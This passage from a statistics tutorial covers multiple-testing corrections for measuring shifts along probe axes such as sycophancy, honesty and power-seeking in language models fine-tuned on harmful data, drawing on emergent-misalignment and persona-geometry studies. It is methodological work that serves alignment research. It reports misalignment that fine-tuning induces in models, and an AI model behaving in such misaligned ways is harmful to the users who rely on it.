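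Selection has visibly affected estimates in research on fine-tuned models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out that the original study of emergent misalignment reported a 20% rate of misaligned answers on eight questions that its researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6%. Chance probably explains only part of this gap, since some questions really elicit more misaligned answers than others, but 20% is still a poor estimate for questions in general.

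The team can avoid the bias by estimating the shift again on new training runs. If it has no new runs, it can at least report Bonferroni confidence intervals, which use the corrected cut-off:

$$\bar{D}_j \pm 4.30\,\frac{S_j}{\sqrt{12}}$$

The probability that all 40 of these intervals contain their true shifts is at least 95%, so the guarantee holds for whichever axis the team picks out afterwards. The interval for sycophancy runs from −3.1 to 13.1, compared with 0.8 to 9.2 before correction.

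### What the team can claim

Suppose the honesty axis had a p-value of 0.0004 and a negative average difference. It passes the corrected threshold, so the team can claim that, across seeds, this harmful dataset moves the model further down the honesty axis than the matched benign one does. The team can also claim the direction of the shift, because the two-sided test limits the risk of getting the sign wrong. The claim covers only one axis and one recipe, and the shift may be too small to affect behaviour.

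Sycophancy does not pass, so the team can't claim that it shifted. The team also can't claim that sycophancy stayed the same, because the corrected interval includes both zero and shifts more than twice as large as the one observed. To support a claim that there was no meaningful shift, the team would need an equivalence test, which checks whether the shift is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

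The fact that only honesty passed also doesn't show that it moved more than sycophancy. In the fine-tuned OLMo-3, the direction from 84 billion tokens raised the evil score by 7.1 points and passed every correction. The direction from 6.03 trillion tokens raised it by 12.4 points but failed both Holm and Bonferroni, because its effect varied more across prompts. Similarly, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* classifies three of 12 open models as inconsistent because insecure code made them significantly more misaligned with one seed but not with the other. In all three, the estimated effect was in the same direction with both seeds, so the two results may well agree.

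A non-significant result can also come from a test that had little chance of detecting anything. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it as a message from another source, such as a user or a tool. The model then pointed out the error significantly more often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, and 9 remained significant after Holm's correction. In the two that were not significant even before correction, the model had already caught the error in about 67% and 77% of 30 cases when it appeared in its own reasoning. The rate still rose in both, by up to 17 percentage points, and Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the high starting rates, which left less room for improvement.

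If sycophancy were the team's only planned test, its result would be significant at the 0.05 level. It would also pass Bonferroni correction with two planned axes, where the threshold is 0.025, but not with three, where the threshold is 0.0167. A team that is limited to 12 pairs should therefore plan very few axes and treat any other axes as leads for later experiments.

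## Axes that move together

Bonferroni and Holm corrections are valid however strongly the 40 axes are correlated, because they allow for the worst case. Correlated axes usually produce a false positive in fewer experiments than in the worst case, so a team that accounts for the correlation can use a less strict threshold. The correlation also makes a long list of significant axes weaker evidence than it looks.

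### Perpendicular axes are not independent

Two axes can be perpendicular and still give nearly the same result in every training run. Let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the whole difference in average activation between the harmful and the benign model of a pair, a list of about 4,000 numbers. The shift on axis $\mathbf{a}$ is $\mathbf{a}^\top\boldsymbol{\Delta}$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ across pairs, which records how its entries vary together from one seed to the next. Then

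$$\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{a}^\top\boldsymbol{\Delta},\ \mathbf{b}^\top\boldsymbol{\Delta}) = \mathbf{a}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{b}$$

Perpendicular axes are guaranteed to have uncorrelated scores only if the runs vary equally in every direction. In that case $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the covariance is zero whenever $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}$ is zero.

Suppose activations had just two dimensions, and $\mathbf{a} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{b} = (0, 1)$. The runs have a standard deviation of 2 along the diagonal between the two axes and 1 across it, which gives

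$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two shifts have a covariance of 1.5 and a variance of 2.5 each, so their correlation is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, even though the axes are perpendicular. Conversely, the axis $(0.51, -0.86)$ is only 59° from $\mathbf{a}$, but its shifts are uncorrelated with those on $\mathbf{a}$.

With thousands of dimensions, a small amount of shared variation is enough to make shifts along perpendicular axes correlate. Suppose the runs vary equally in all 4,096 directions except one, where their standard deviation is about 12 times as large. That direction carries less than 4% of the total variance. But if two perpendicular axes each have a cosine of 0.1 with it (an angle of 84°), the shifts along them have a correlation of 0.6.

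Making the axes perpendicular therefore doesn't make the tests independent. The team has to estimate how the shifts correlate across runs, and 12 pairs give only a rough estimate. Even if two axes are unrelated, their observed correlation over 12 pairs will be above 0.58 or below −0.58 about 5% of the time.

### False positives arrive in clusters

All 40 tests use the same 24 models, so a chance deviation in one model can affect many of the results. In the running example, the fifth pair has the largest difference on sycophancy, 15. Without this pair, $t$ would fall from 2.64 to 2.25, barely above the cut-off of 2.23 for 11 pairs. If the fifth harmful run also drifted upward on a dozen other axes, those results would partly depend on it too.

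A single extreme run can't make an axis significant, because it raises the standard deviation along with the average. If one difference is huge and the other 11 are close to zero, $t$ is close to 1. The greater risk is that several runs happen to shift the same way along a direction that many axes share. Then all those axes look shifted, each with a fairly large $t$.

The following table shows the effect for 40 axes with no true shift, each tested at 0.05. I assume the test statistics are normal and every pair of axes has the same correlation.

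| Correlation between axes | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one | Average number when there is at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 2.3 | 0.00002 |
| 0.6 | 2.00 | 0.47 | 4.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 40 | 0.05 |

The expected number stays at $m\alpha$ whatever the correlation. *Controlling the proportion of false positives in multiple dependent tests* (2004) makes use of this for genome scans. It limits the proportion of false positives among all positive results, and the threshold this requires doesn't depend on the correlation between tests. (That proportion divides one expected count by another, so it differs slightly from the FDR, which averages the ratio itself.)

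The last column matters most for reading a paper. If the axes were independent, getting ten significant axes out of 40 by chance would be almost impossible. With a correlation of 0.6, it happens in about one experiment in 18 even when no axis has moved.

Ten correlated hits are therefore not ten confirmations. If ten axes have the same variance and correlation $\rho$, their average shift is as precise as the average over

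$$\frac{10}{1 + 9\rho}$$

independent axes. For $\rho = 0.6$ that is about 1.6. Adding more axes hardly helps, because the number can never exceed $1/\rho$, or about 1.7. Twelve new pairs of training runs would add much more.

### One shift behind 200 roles

A 2026 study of persona geometry shows how much of the movement on many axes can be a single movement. The researchers compared published models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning with their originals. For every model, they built vectors for a set of roles, including the default assistant, by averaging activations while the model played each role. Each model family had between 48 and 200 roles available.

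They then averaged the shifts of all roles in a fine-tuned model. This common shift accounted for most of the movement, measured by squared length. If the shifts had been independent and random, their average would have accounted for about 1%. No role moved against the common shift. A set of emotion vectors also moved mostly by one common shift, and Nghiem and colleagues' seven-trait monitor has a dominant drift axis.

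The common shift also appeared in a control model that was narrowly fine-tuned but remained aligned and coherent. Two hundred roles moving together are therefore evidence of fine-tuning but not of misalignment, as the researchers also conclude. However, steering against the common shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models, though not in Llama, so in some models the shift probably includes something relevant to misalignment.

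They found a more specific indicator in the assistant role. Within each family, the further the assistant had moved beyond the typical role, the more often the model gave misaligned answers. They recomputed the measure on 1,000 random halves of the set of roles, and the relationship kept its sign in 99.9% of draws. This shows that the result doesn't depend on which roles they chose, but it is very little evidence about new fine-tuned models, because every half used the same three to five models per family. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so chance could easily produce the observed order. Only the Qwen family had enough models for a significant result.

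The researchers also correlated many geometric measures, taken at five depths in the network, with the misalignment rate. The strongest correlations lay in two bands, one early and one deep. None survived correction for all the tests, and the researchers call the results suggestive. Nearby layers of the same models share their chance deviations, so one coincidence can produce a whole band of strong correlations. A band is therefore not necessarily stronger evidence than a single isolated correlation.

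Traits set by a prompt also move together. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, told two language models to love a certain animal or feel a certain emotion, and compared their internal states with those under a neutral prompt. A component shared by all traits made up 77% to 95% of the reproducible shift. This component seems to come from attending to any target, since loving, hating and merely thinking about something moved the models in similar directions. Cosines between the raw shifts for different traits ranged from 0.56 to 0.96. To isolate what was specific to a trait, Kim and Choi subtracted the shift for another trait.

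Axes can share an average shift without having correlated errors. If every harmful run moved exactly the same distance along one line, many axes would truly shift, but the runs would add no correlated noise. Runs rarely move exactly the same distance, though. When the distance varies with the seed, scores on all the axes that overlap with the line vary together, and $\Sigma$ has a large variance in that direction. The line may even be similar across datasets. Nadaf found that independently trained misaligned models shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 under an empirical null.

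Subtracting the common shift removes some of the dependence between axes. But in the persona-geometry study, a single component accounted for 17% to 54% of the remaining movement, compared with 1% to 3% under a matched null. The team would therefore still need a correction that allows for correlated axes.

### Counting effective tests

One response is to estimate how many independent tests the 40 correlated tests are equivalent to, and divide $\alpha$ by that number rather than by 40. Geneticists developed several formulas for this because neighbouring genetic variants are often strongly correlated. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* describes the main formulas, which all use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. These eigenvalues describe how the variation divides among uncorrelated combinations of the tests. If $M$ axes are uncorrelated,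 all the eigenvalues are 1, and if the axes are identical, one eigenvalue is $M$ and the rest are 0.

The formula by Cheverud and Nyholt uses the variance of the eigenvalues:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = 1 + (M-1)\left(1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\lambda)}{M}\right)$$

If every pair of axes has correlation $\rho$, one eigenvalue is $1 + (M-1)\rho$ and the others are $1-\rho$. Their variance is $M\rho^2$, and the formula becomes

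$$M_{\text{eff}} = 1 + (M-1)(1-\rho^2)$$

With 40 axes and $\rho = 0.6$ this gives $1 + 39 \times 0.64$, or about 26. The threshold rises from 0.00125 to 0.0019.

The result is only approximate, since the eigenvalues don't determine the chance of a false positive. Li and Ji's formula uses the same eigenvalues but adds up the fractional part of each one, plus 1 if the eigenvalue is at least 1. It gives 17 effective tests, compared with 26 from Nyholt's formula. For normal test statistics, correcting for about 19 tests would hold the FWER at 5%, so Nyholt's formula is too strict here and Li and Ji's is slightly too lenient. Simulations of ten gene regions showed the same pattern.

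Nyholt's formula can be much further off. For two groups of 20 identical axes, with no correlation between the groups, it gives 21 tests instead of the correct two.

The equivalent number of independent axes also depends on the threshold. The 40 axes with correlation 0.6 have the same FWER as 12 or 13 independent ones at an uncorrected level of 0.05, and the same as 19 at the corrected level. Correlation matters less for extreme results because an axis usually needs a large deviation of its own, in addition to the shared one, to produce them.

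The team also has to estimate the correlations from only 12 pairs. A correlation matrix computed from 12 observations has at most 11 eigenvalues above zero. Each contributes less than 2 to Li and Ji's count, so their formula would give fewer than 22 effective tests even if all 40 axes were independent. Correcting for that count would then leave the true FWER above 8%. Nyholt's formula is less sensitive to the small sample and would give about 36 or 37 effective tests on average. These formulas can help plan how many runs to train, but they don't guarantee control of the FWER.

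### The max-T test

The max-T test avoids estimating an effective number. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* states, for brain images, that there is at least one false positive exactly when the largest statistic among the true null hypotheses exceeds the threshold. The team therefore only needs to know how large the largest of its 40 statistics tends to be by chance, which it can estimate from its own data by flipping signs.

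Arrange the differences $D_{ij}$ in a table with one row per pair of training runs and one column per axis.

1. Compute $t_j$ for each axis and ignore its sign.
2. Choose a plus or a minus for each row, and multiply the whole row by it.
3. Recompute all 40 statistics from the flipped table, and keep only the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat this for every possible pattern of signs, including the original one.
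5. The adjusted p-value of axis $j$ is the share of patterns whose largest value is at least $|t_j|$.

Flipping the whole row keeps the correlation between axes. A run that is high on sycophancy and low on honesty becomes low on sycophancy and high on honesty, so the two scores still move in opposite directions. When many axes are strongly correlated, they tend to be large in the same flip patterns, so the maximum is smaller on average than for independent axes, and the cut-off is lower. Flipping each axis separately would destroy the correlation and lose the lower cut-off.

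Suppose another team has only 8 pairs, and its differences on honesty are −9, −11, −8, −10, −12, −9, −10 and −11. The average is −10 and $t$ is −21.6. There are $2^8 = 256$ sign patterns. If the team flips only the first pair, $t$ on honesty falls to −3.2, and no other pattern except the original and its mirror image, in which every sign is reversed, gives an absolute value above 3.5. Suppose the largest statistic on any of the other 39 axes, over all patterns, is 8. Then only the original pattern and its mirror image have a maximum of 21.6 or more, so

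$$p_{\text{adj}} = \frac{2}{256} = 0.0078$$

This p-value is already corrected for 40 axes. A sign-flip test on honesty alone also gives 0.0078, but a Bonferroni correction would raise it to 0.31.

Only a very consistent shift gives this result. With 8 pairs and 40 independent axes, the largest statistic over the other patterns is typically around 7, so the average difference must be about two and a half times the standard deviation of the differences. In the running example, that ratio is only 0.76 for sycophancy. An axis passes at 0.05 if its statistic is matched or exceeded in at most 12 of the 256 patterns, including its own two.

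With the normal approximation and a correlation of 0.6, the max-T cut-off for 40 axes is about 3.0, compared with 3.23 for Bonferroni. The lower cut-off raises the power from 34% to about 42% for a shift that a single test would detect 80% of the time. The adjusted p-value for sycophancy would fall from 0.92 to about 0.28, which is still far from significant. No correlation could bring it below 0.029, the sign-flip p-value for sycophancy alone.

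Hemerik gives an example with five cars and ten of their characteristics, each tested for a link with fuel economy. The five cars can be reordered in 120 ways. At a level of 0.10, the max-T cut-off for the correlation was 0.931, and two characteristics passed it, with correlations of 0.953 and 0.941. Separate permutation tests with a Bonferroni correction could not reject any null hypothesis, because their smallest adjusted p-value was 1/6. In a larger dataset, with 4,088 genes measured in 71 samples of bacteria, Holm's procedure rejected 53 null hypotheses and max-T rejected 74.

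Other fields also rearrange whole units to keep dependence intact. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* describes flipping each participant's entire curve of brain measurements and taking the largest $t$ over all time lags. Kim and Choi tested, across six output formats, whether a trait's internal direction matched its own pattern of outputs better than those of seven other traits. They relabelled the traits the same way in every format, so that similar results in several formats could not count as independent evidence. The p-value was 1 in 40,320, the smallest possible, because eight traits can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

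The choice of statistic affects which axes can pass. *More Power by using Fewer Permutations* (2023) describes a sign-flip max-T test that compares averages without dividing by their standard errors. This works well if all axes are equally noisy. Otherwise the noisiest axis produces most of the maxima, and a steady shift on a less noisy axis can't exceed them. In *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (2014), Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues recommend statistics such as $t$, whose distribution doesn't depend on the scale of measurement.

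### What the sign flips assume

A permutation test assumes exchangeability, meaning that rearranging the data would not change their joint distribution if the null hypothesis were true. For sign flips, the rows must be independent, and each row must be as likely to occur with all its signs reversed as in its original form. Winkler and colleagues call this the assumption of independent and symmetric errors. It doesn't require normal distributions or equal variances across pairs.

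The assumption needs to hold only for the axes with no true shift. Hemerik's proof of strong control relies on this. Sign flips don't change the distribution of the largest statistic among those axes, so its original value is in the top 5% of its values across all sign patterns in at most 5% of experiments. The team doesn't know which axes these are, so it takes the maximum over all 40, which can only raise the cut-off.

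If harmful and benign training have exactly the same effect, the two models in a pair are interchangeable. Swapping them reverses every sign in the pair's row, so the symmetry holds. An average shift of zero is a weaker condition and doesn't guarantee symmetry. Suppose the harmful dataset lowers honesty by about 1 in 90% of runs and raises it by about 9 in the other 10%. The true average shift is zero, but 28% of experiments with 12 pairs contain none of the unusual runs. All 12 differences are then close to −1, and a test of this axis alone gives the smallest possible p-value. The t-test also fails here. If the unusual runs affect many axes at once, the false positives will again cluster.

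*Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that a basic sign-flip test controls its false positive rate at any sample size if the contributions are symmetric. If they are skewed, the guarantee holds only as the number of observations grows, so it gives little assurance with 12 pairs. The team should at least plot the differences and look for a few runs that behave unlike the rest.

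Pairs that share a benign model or a dataset are not independent. *Multi-level block permutation* handles dependent observations by grouping them into blocks and rearranging each block as a whole. Suppose the 12 pairs came from four harmful datasets with three seeds each, and the team wanted to make a claim about harmful medical advice in general. It would have to flip all three pairs from a dataset together. That leaves 16 patterns and a smallest p-value of 0.125, so the test could never be significant at 0.05.

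### The step-down version

Hemerik credits max-T to Westfall and Young, whose 1993 method also has a step-down version that improves on the basic test as Holm improves on Bonferroni. The team first rejects every null hypothesis whose statistic exceeds the cut-off. It then removes those axes from the table and recomputes the maxima over the remaining ones, which gives a new cut-off that is the same or lower. It repeats this until no further axis passes. In the car example, removing the two significant characteristics lowered the cut-off only from 0.931 to 0.929, and no others passed.

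The later steps preserve strong control. If the first step rejects no true null hypothesis, every axis without a shift is still in the table at the second step, so the maximum over the table still covers all of them. The same argument applies to each further step. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) gives a general framework for such procedures. It separates exact methods from methods that estimate the distribution of the maximum, which guarantee control only for large samples.

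*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) compares the method with an ideal procedure that uses the true joint distribution of the p-values to set the best single threshold. The optimality result applies in the limit of large samples. With 12 pairs, the test controls false positives if the symmetry assumption holds, but the team can't assume that its power is close to the best possible.

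## When a joint test of all axes is needed

Bonferroni, Holm and max-T all flag individual axes. Some claims are about the model's trait profile, meaning all 40 shifts taken together, such as the claim that fine-tuning on harmful medical advice changes the profile somewhere. Many small shifts can together support this claim even if no single axis passes a corrected threshold.

Another claim is that medical and financial advice produce different profiles. Two lists of significant axes can't establish this. If the honesty shift is significant for one recipe and narrowly misses significance for the other, the two shifts may still be the same size. A team may also want to claim that a pattern across axes separates dangerous from benign training. Both kinds of training might lower harmlessness and raise confidence, but in different proportions.

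A joint test is a single test of the null hypothesis that all 40 true average shifts are zero. The smallest adjusted p-value from a max-T test also tests this hypothesis, but it uses only the largest of the 40 statistics. To compare two harmful recipes with shared seeds, the team subtracts one profile from the other within each seed and tests whether the average difference is zero on every axis. This test can also reject if one recipe produces the same pattern as the other at half the strength. The team could first scale every profile to the same length, but the direction of a very short profile is mostly noise.

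### Hotelling's T²

The classical joint test generalises the paired t-test. Let $\mathbf{D}_i$ be the list of differences in pair $i$, with one entry per axis, $\bar{\mathbf{d}}$ the average of these lists over the $n$ pairs, and $S$ their covariance matrix, estimated from the same pairs. Hotelling's statistic is

$$T^2 = n\,\bar{\mathbf{d}}^\top S^{-1}\,\bar{\mathbf{d}}$$

With one axis, $S$ is the squared standard deviation and $T^2$ is $t^2$. $S^{-1}$ adjusts for how noisy each axis is and, when there are several, how they vary together across seeds.

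$T^2$ is also the largest squared t statistic that any weighted combination of the axes can produce. Suppose the team gives the axes weights $\mathbf{w}$ and computes the combined difference $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{D}_i$ in each pair. The squared t statistic for this combination is

$$t^2(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{n\,(\mathbf{w}^\top\bar{\mathbf{d}})^2}{\mathbf{w}^\top S\,\mathbf{w}}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

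$$(\mathbf{w}^\top\bar{\mathbf{d}})^2 = \big((S^{1/2}\mathbf{w})^\top(S^{-1/2}\bar{\mathbf{d}})\big)^2 \le (\mathbf{w}^\top S\,\mathbf{w})\,(\bar{\mathbf{d}}^\top S^{-1}\bar{\mathbf{d}})$$

so $t^2(\mathbf{w})$ never exceeds $T^2$. The two are equal when $\mathbf{w}$ is proportional to $S^{-1}\bar{\mathbf{d}}$. For comparisons of two groups, *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) identifies the best weights with Fisher's discriminant direction, a standard way of separating groups.

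This is an example of the union-intersection principle from Roy's *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction* (1953). All the shifts are zero exactly when every weighted combination has a true average of zero, so the joint null hypothesis is the intersection of infinitely many simple ones, one for each combination. The test rejects the joint null if any combination gives a large enough t. Because the cut-off is set for the largest of these t statistics, the team can look at the data, pick the combination that stands out most, and still have a valid test.

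A weighted combination of probe axes is itself a direction in activation space. $T^2$ therefore covers every direction that the axes can form, and its value stays the same if the team replaces the axes with another set that can form the same directions. Perlman (2019) notes in *On the Feasibility of Parsimonious Variable Selection for Hotelling's T^2-test* that $T^2$ is the most powerful test with this property. But the property also means that the test does not use the labels on the axes, which are usually what the team cares about.

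### How joint and single-axis tests can disagree

For two axes, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the average shifts divided by their standard errors, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. If the team has so many pairs that it practically knows the covariance, then

$$T^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

and the cut-off at the 0.05 level is 5.99. The following examples make the same assumption, with cut-offs from the chi-squared distribution.

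| Observed statistics | Axes that pass Bonferroni | $T^2$ | Cut-off | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and −0.5, correlation 0.8 | None | 10.3 | 5.99 | Rejects |
| 2.3 and 2.3, correlation 0.9 | Both | 5.6 | 5.99 | Does not reject |
| 40 independent axes, each 1.5 | None | 90 | 55.8 | Rejects |
| 40 axes with correlation 0.6, each 1.5 | None | 3.7 | 55.8 | Does not reject |
| 40 independent axes, one at 3.5 and the rest typical noise | One | About 51 | 55.8 | Does not reject |

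In the first row, the two axes might be sycophancy and flattery. Seeds that raise one usually raise the other, so a rise in one and a fall in the other is unusual. The difference $z_1 - z_2$ is 2.0, but its standard deviation is only $\sqrt{2(1-0.8)} = 0.63$, which gives a statistic of 3.2. Neither axis is significant alone, even at an uncorrected 0.05, but the joint test gives a p-value of about 0.006.

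In the second row, both axes pass the Bonferroni cut-off of 2.24, but their correlation is 0.9, so they measure almost the same thing. Their sum has a statistic of 2.36, hardly more than either axis alone, and their difference is zero. The sum falls short of the cut-off for $T^2$, which is 2.45 (the square root of 5.99) because the test also allows for the other combinations the team could have picked. The Bonferroni result is still valid, and the team can claim that both axes moved.

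The third row shows the main advantage of a joint test. A single statistic of 1.5 has a p-value of 0.13, but 40 independent statistics of 1.5 have a joint p-value of about 0.00001. That result depends heavily on independence. In the fourth row the axes have a correlation of 0.6, so one chance deviation could produce all 40 readings, and together they provide almost no evidence.

In the last row, by contrast, fine-tuning shifts the models along only one axis. The other 39 axes add about 39 to $T^2$ by chance, which hides the one real shift. *A Bayes-Motivated Quadratic-Form Test for High-Dimensional Mean Testing* (2025) lists tests based on the largest difference as the usual choice when only a few entries differ. A team should therefore choose a joint test if it expects many small shifts and a max-T test if it expects a few large ones, and it should choose before seeing the results.

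### Why 12 pairs are too few for T²

With 40 axes and 12 pairs, the team can't compute $T^2$ because the covariance matrix $S$ has no inverse. $S$ has 820 distinct entries, and the team has only 480 numbers from which to estimate them. With 40 weights to choose and only 12 pairs to fit, the team can almost always find a weighted combination of the axes whose difference is exactly 1 in every pair. That combination has no variation, which is why $S$ can't be inverted, and its t statistic is infinite even if the data are pure noise.

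$T^2$ exists for up to 11 axes, but it's weak long before that. *Lurking Variable Detection via Dimensional Analysis* (2017) gives the cut-off for normally distributed data with $d$ axes:

$$T^2 > \frac{d(n-1)}{n-d}\,F_{d,\,n-d}$$

where $F_{d,n-d}$ is the upper 5% point of the F distribution. With 12 pairs the cut-off rises steeply:

| Axes | Cut-off with 12 pairs | Cut-off if the covariance is known |
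|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 31 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 75 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 1,067 | 18.3 |
| 12 or more | Undefined | 21.0 or more |

For seven axes, the best combination needs a t of at least 8.7 to be significant, because seven free weights can closely fit the noise in 12 pairs. If one of seven independent axes really moved by three quarters of the standard deviation of the differences, $T^2$ would detect this about one time in six, or 43% of the time if the team knew the covariance. A Bonferroni correction would find the axis about 30% of the time. Even if all seven axes moved that much, $T^2$ would reject in about 80% of experiments, while Bonferroni would find at least one axis in more than 90%.

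Perlman studied the same problem for very small samples. In one of his cases, there are ten variables and 12 observations, all variables shift equally, and every pair has the same correlation. If the shifts are large enough, at least one $T^2$ test on two variables has more power than the test on all ten for every correlation above −0.10 (the lowest possible is −0.11). This supports reducing the number of axes before testing, although Perlman calls the evidence fragmentary and the comparison assumes that the researcher already knows which two variables to test.

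### Joint tests for more axes than pairs

The team can reduce the 40 axes to a few composites, such as the average shift on all safety-related axes, with each axis signed to match the predicted direction. With one composite, the cut-off for $t$ is the usual 2.20, and with two, the cut-off for $T^2$ is only 9.0. A composite is very sensitive if the prediction is right. In the example of 40 independent axes at 1.5 each, the average has a statistic of $1.5 \times \sqrt{40} = 9.5$. If half of the signs were wrong, the shifts would cancel and the statistic would be zero. The team must fix the weights before it measures the models, or take them from other training runs. If it chooses the weights from the 12 pairs, it needs the much higher $T^2$ cut-off.

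Alternatively, the team can keep all 40 axes and use a statistic that doesn't involve $S^{-1}$. The simplest is the sum of the squared t statistics, $Q = \sum_j t_j^2$. The team can find its p-value with the same sign flips as in the max-T test, using $Q$ in place of the largest t. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), sign flips work with any statistic and in any number of dimensions, under the same symmetry assumption.

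A joint test of all 40 axes gives one p-value, so the team doesn't have to multiply it by 40 to correct for multiple tests. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026), which compares two layers or models with sign flips, notes that the test can reject only if $2^{n-1} \ge 1/\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. At the 0.05 level, a joint test therefore needs at least six pairs, while Bonferroni-corrected sign-flip tests of 40 axes need at least 11.

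Summing squares ignores correlations between the axes, which can reverse the test's result. In the first two-axis example, the sum of squares is 2.5 and the cut-off is about 7.1, so the test misses the unusual combination that $T^2$ detected. In the second, the sum is 10.6 and the cut-off is about 7.4, so the test rejects where $T^2$ did not. Summing squares also counts the same shift several times if several axes point in nearly the same direction. Ten versions of sycophancy among the 40 axes would give sycophancy about ten times the weight of a trait with one axis.

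Statisticians have studied a close relative of $Q$ in detail, the squared length of the average difference. Bai and Saranadasa proposed it in 1996 for data with many dimensions. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, later removed the terms that carry no information about the average. Both papers compare two separate groups, but *Hypothesis Testing of One-Sample Mean Vector in Distributed Frameworks* (2021) reviews one-sample versions, which suit paired differences. In that setting the two statistics are the same number:

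$$\lVert\bar{\mathbf{d}}\rVert^2 - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{n} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\mathbf{D}_i^\top\mathbf{D}_k$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(S)$ is the sum of the axes' variances. The left side is Bai and Saranadasa's form, which subtracts $\operatorname{tr}(S)/n$ because noise alone makes the squared length of an average positive. The right side is Chen and Qin's form, which multiplies only lists from different pairs. If those pairs are independent and there is no true shift, each product averages zero. With true shifts, both sides average the sum of the squared true shifts.

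The cut-off is harder to find. Both original papers take it from the normal distribution, which is accurate only if no single component dominates the variation. For Chen and Qin, the ratio $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^4)/\operatorname{tr}^2(\Sigma^2)$ has to be close to zero, where $\Sigma$ is the true covariance matrix. For 40 independent axes with equal variances, the ratio is 0.025. If every pair of axes has a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.98, so the condition fails. Wang and Xu (2021), in *An approximate randomization test*, point out that this often happens when common factors affect the variables, as they probably do for probe axes.

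Wang and Xu also derive the statistic's possible large-sample distributions. If one component accounts for nearly all the variation, the distribution is a shifted and rescaled chi-squared with one degree of freedom. A test at a nominal 5% level then rejects a true null hypothesis 6.8% of the time, which is tolerable. At a nominal 0.1% level, it does so about 2% of the time, roughly 20 times the nominal rate. This matters for a team that runs many joint tests, because correcting for their number means using a stricter level for each test.

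Sign flips avoid the problem because they keep the correlations in the data. They leave the length of every $\mathbf{D}_i$ unchanged, so the squared length, Bai and Saranadasa's statistic and Chen and Qin's all give the same p-value. In simulations with two separate groups, Wang and Xu found that two common bootstrap methods, which resample or reweight the data, did not work well for Chen and Qin's statistic. *Tests for the mean of high-dimensional data* (2026) proves that a bootstrap is valid for one-sample tests as the number of observations grows, but this result gives little assurance with 12 pairs.

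A very noisy axis can dominate a sum of raw squares. $Q$ avoids this by dividing each shift by its standard error, so it seems the better default when the axes have very different noise levels.

### From a joint rejection to particular axes

A joint rejection shows that at least one true shift is not zero, but neither the rejection nor the best weights identify which axes shifted. In the first two-axis example, the weights are about 5.3 and −4.7, a contrast between sycophancy and flattery. Fine-tuning could have raised one, lowered the other, or done both.

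Perlman advised a web designer who had about 20 physiological measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, on about 100 people. A $T^2$ test showed that people responded differently to a new page design than to the current one. The designer then wanted to describe the difference with just one or two of the measurements, but the test couldn't provide such a description.

Testing each axis without correction after the joint test rejects gives only weak control. Suppose there are three axes, and honesty shifted a lot while sycophancy and power-seeking did not shift at all. The joint test correctly rejects almost every time, so the other two axes are then tested without correction. If those two tests are independent and each is run at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is nearly 10%.

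The missing step is a joint test of just sycophancy and power-seeking. Closed testing adds every test of this kind. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, describe it as follows:

1. Form every possible group of axes, from single axes up to all of them.
2. For each group, test at level $\alpha$ the hypothesis that no axis in the group moved.
3. Reject a group's hypothesis only if its own test rejects and the tests of all larger groups that contain it reject too.

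To report an effect on honesty specifically in the three-axis example, the team needs to reject the null hypothesis for honesty alone, the joint null for honesty paired with each of the other two axes, and the joint null for all three.

This restores strong control, however many axes really moved. The axes that did not move form one of the groups, and the test of that group rejects in at most 5% of experiments. The team can name one of these axes only if that test rejects, so the chance of naming one or more wrongly is also at most 5%. The argument holds without independence, as long as the test for each group is valid. Holm's procedure is a special case that tests each group with Bonferroni.

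Closed testing can also give a lower bound on how many axes moved. In Goeman and Solari's example, the procedure rejects the hypothesis for axis 1, for every pair and for all three axes, but not for axis 2 or axis 3 alone. A researcher who wants only names would report axis 1. But the rejection for axes 2 and 3 together shows that at least one of them moved, so at least two of the three axes moved. In general, for any set $R$ of axes,

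$$\text{axes in } R \text{ that moved} \;\ge\; |R| - u(R)$$

where $|R|$ is the number of axes in $R$ and $u(R)$ is the size of the largest group within $R$ whose hypothesis the procedure did not reject. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) explains that an analyst can study the data and then choose any set of interest. All the bounds hold together with at least 95% probability.

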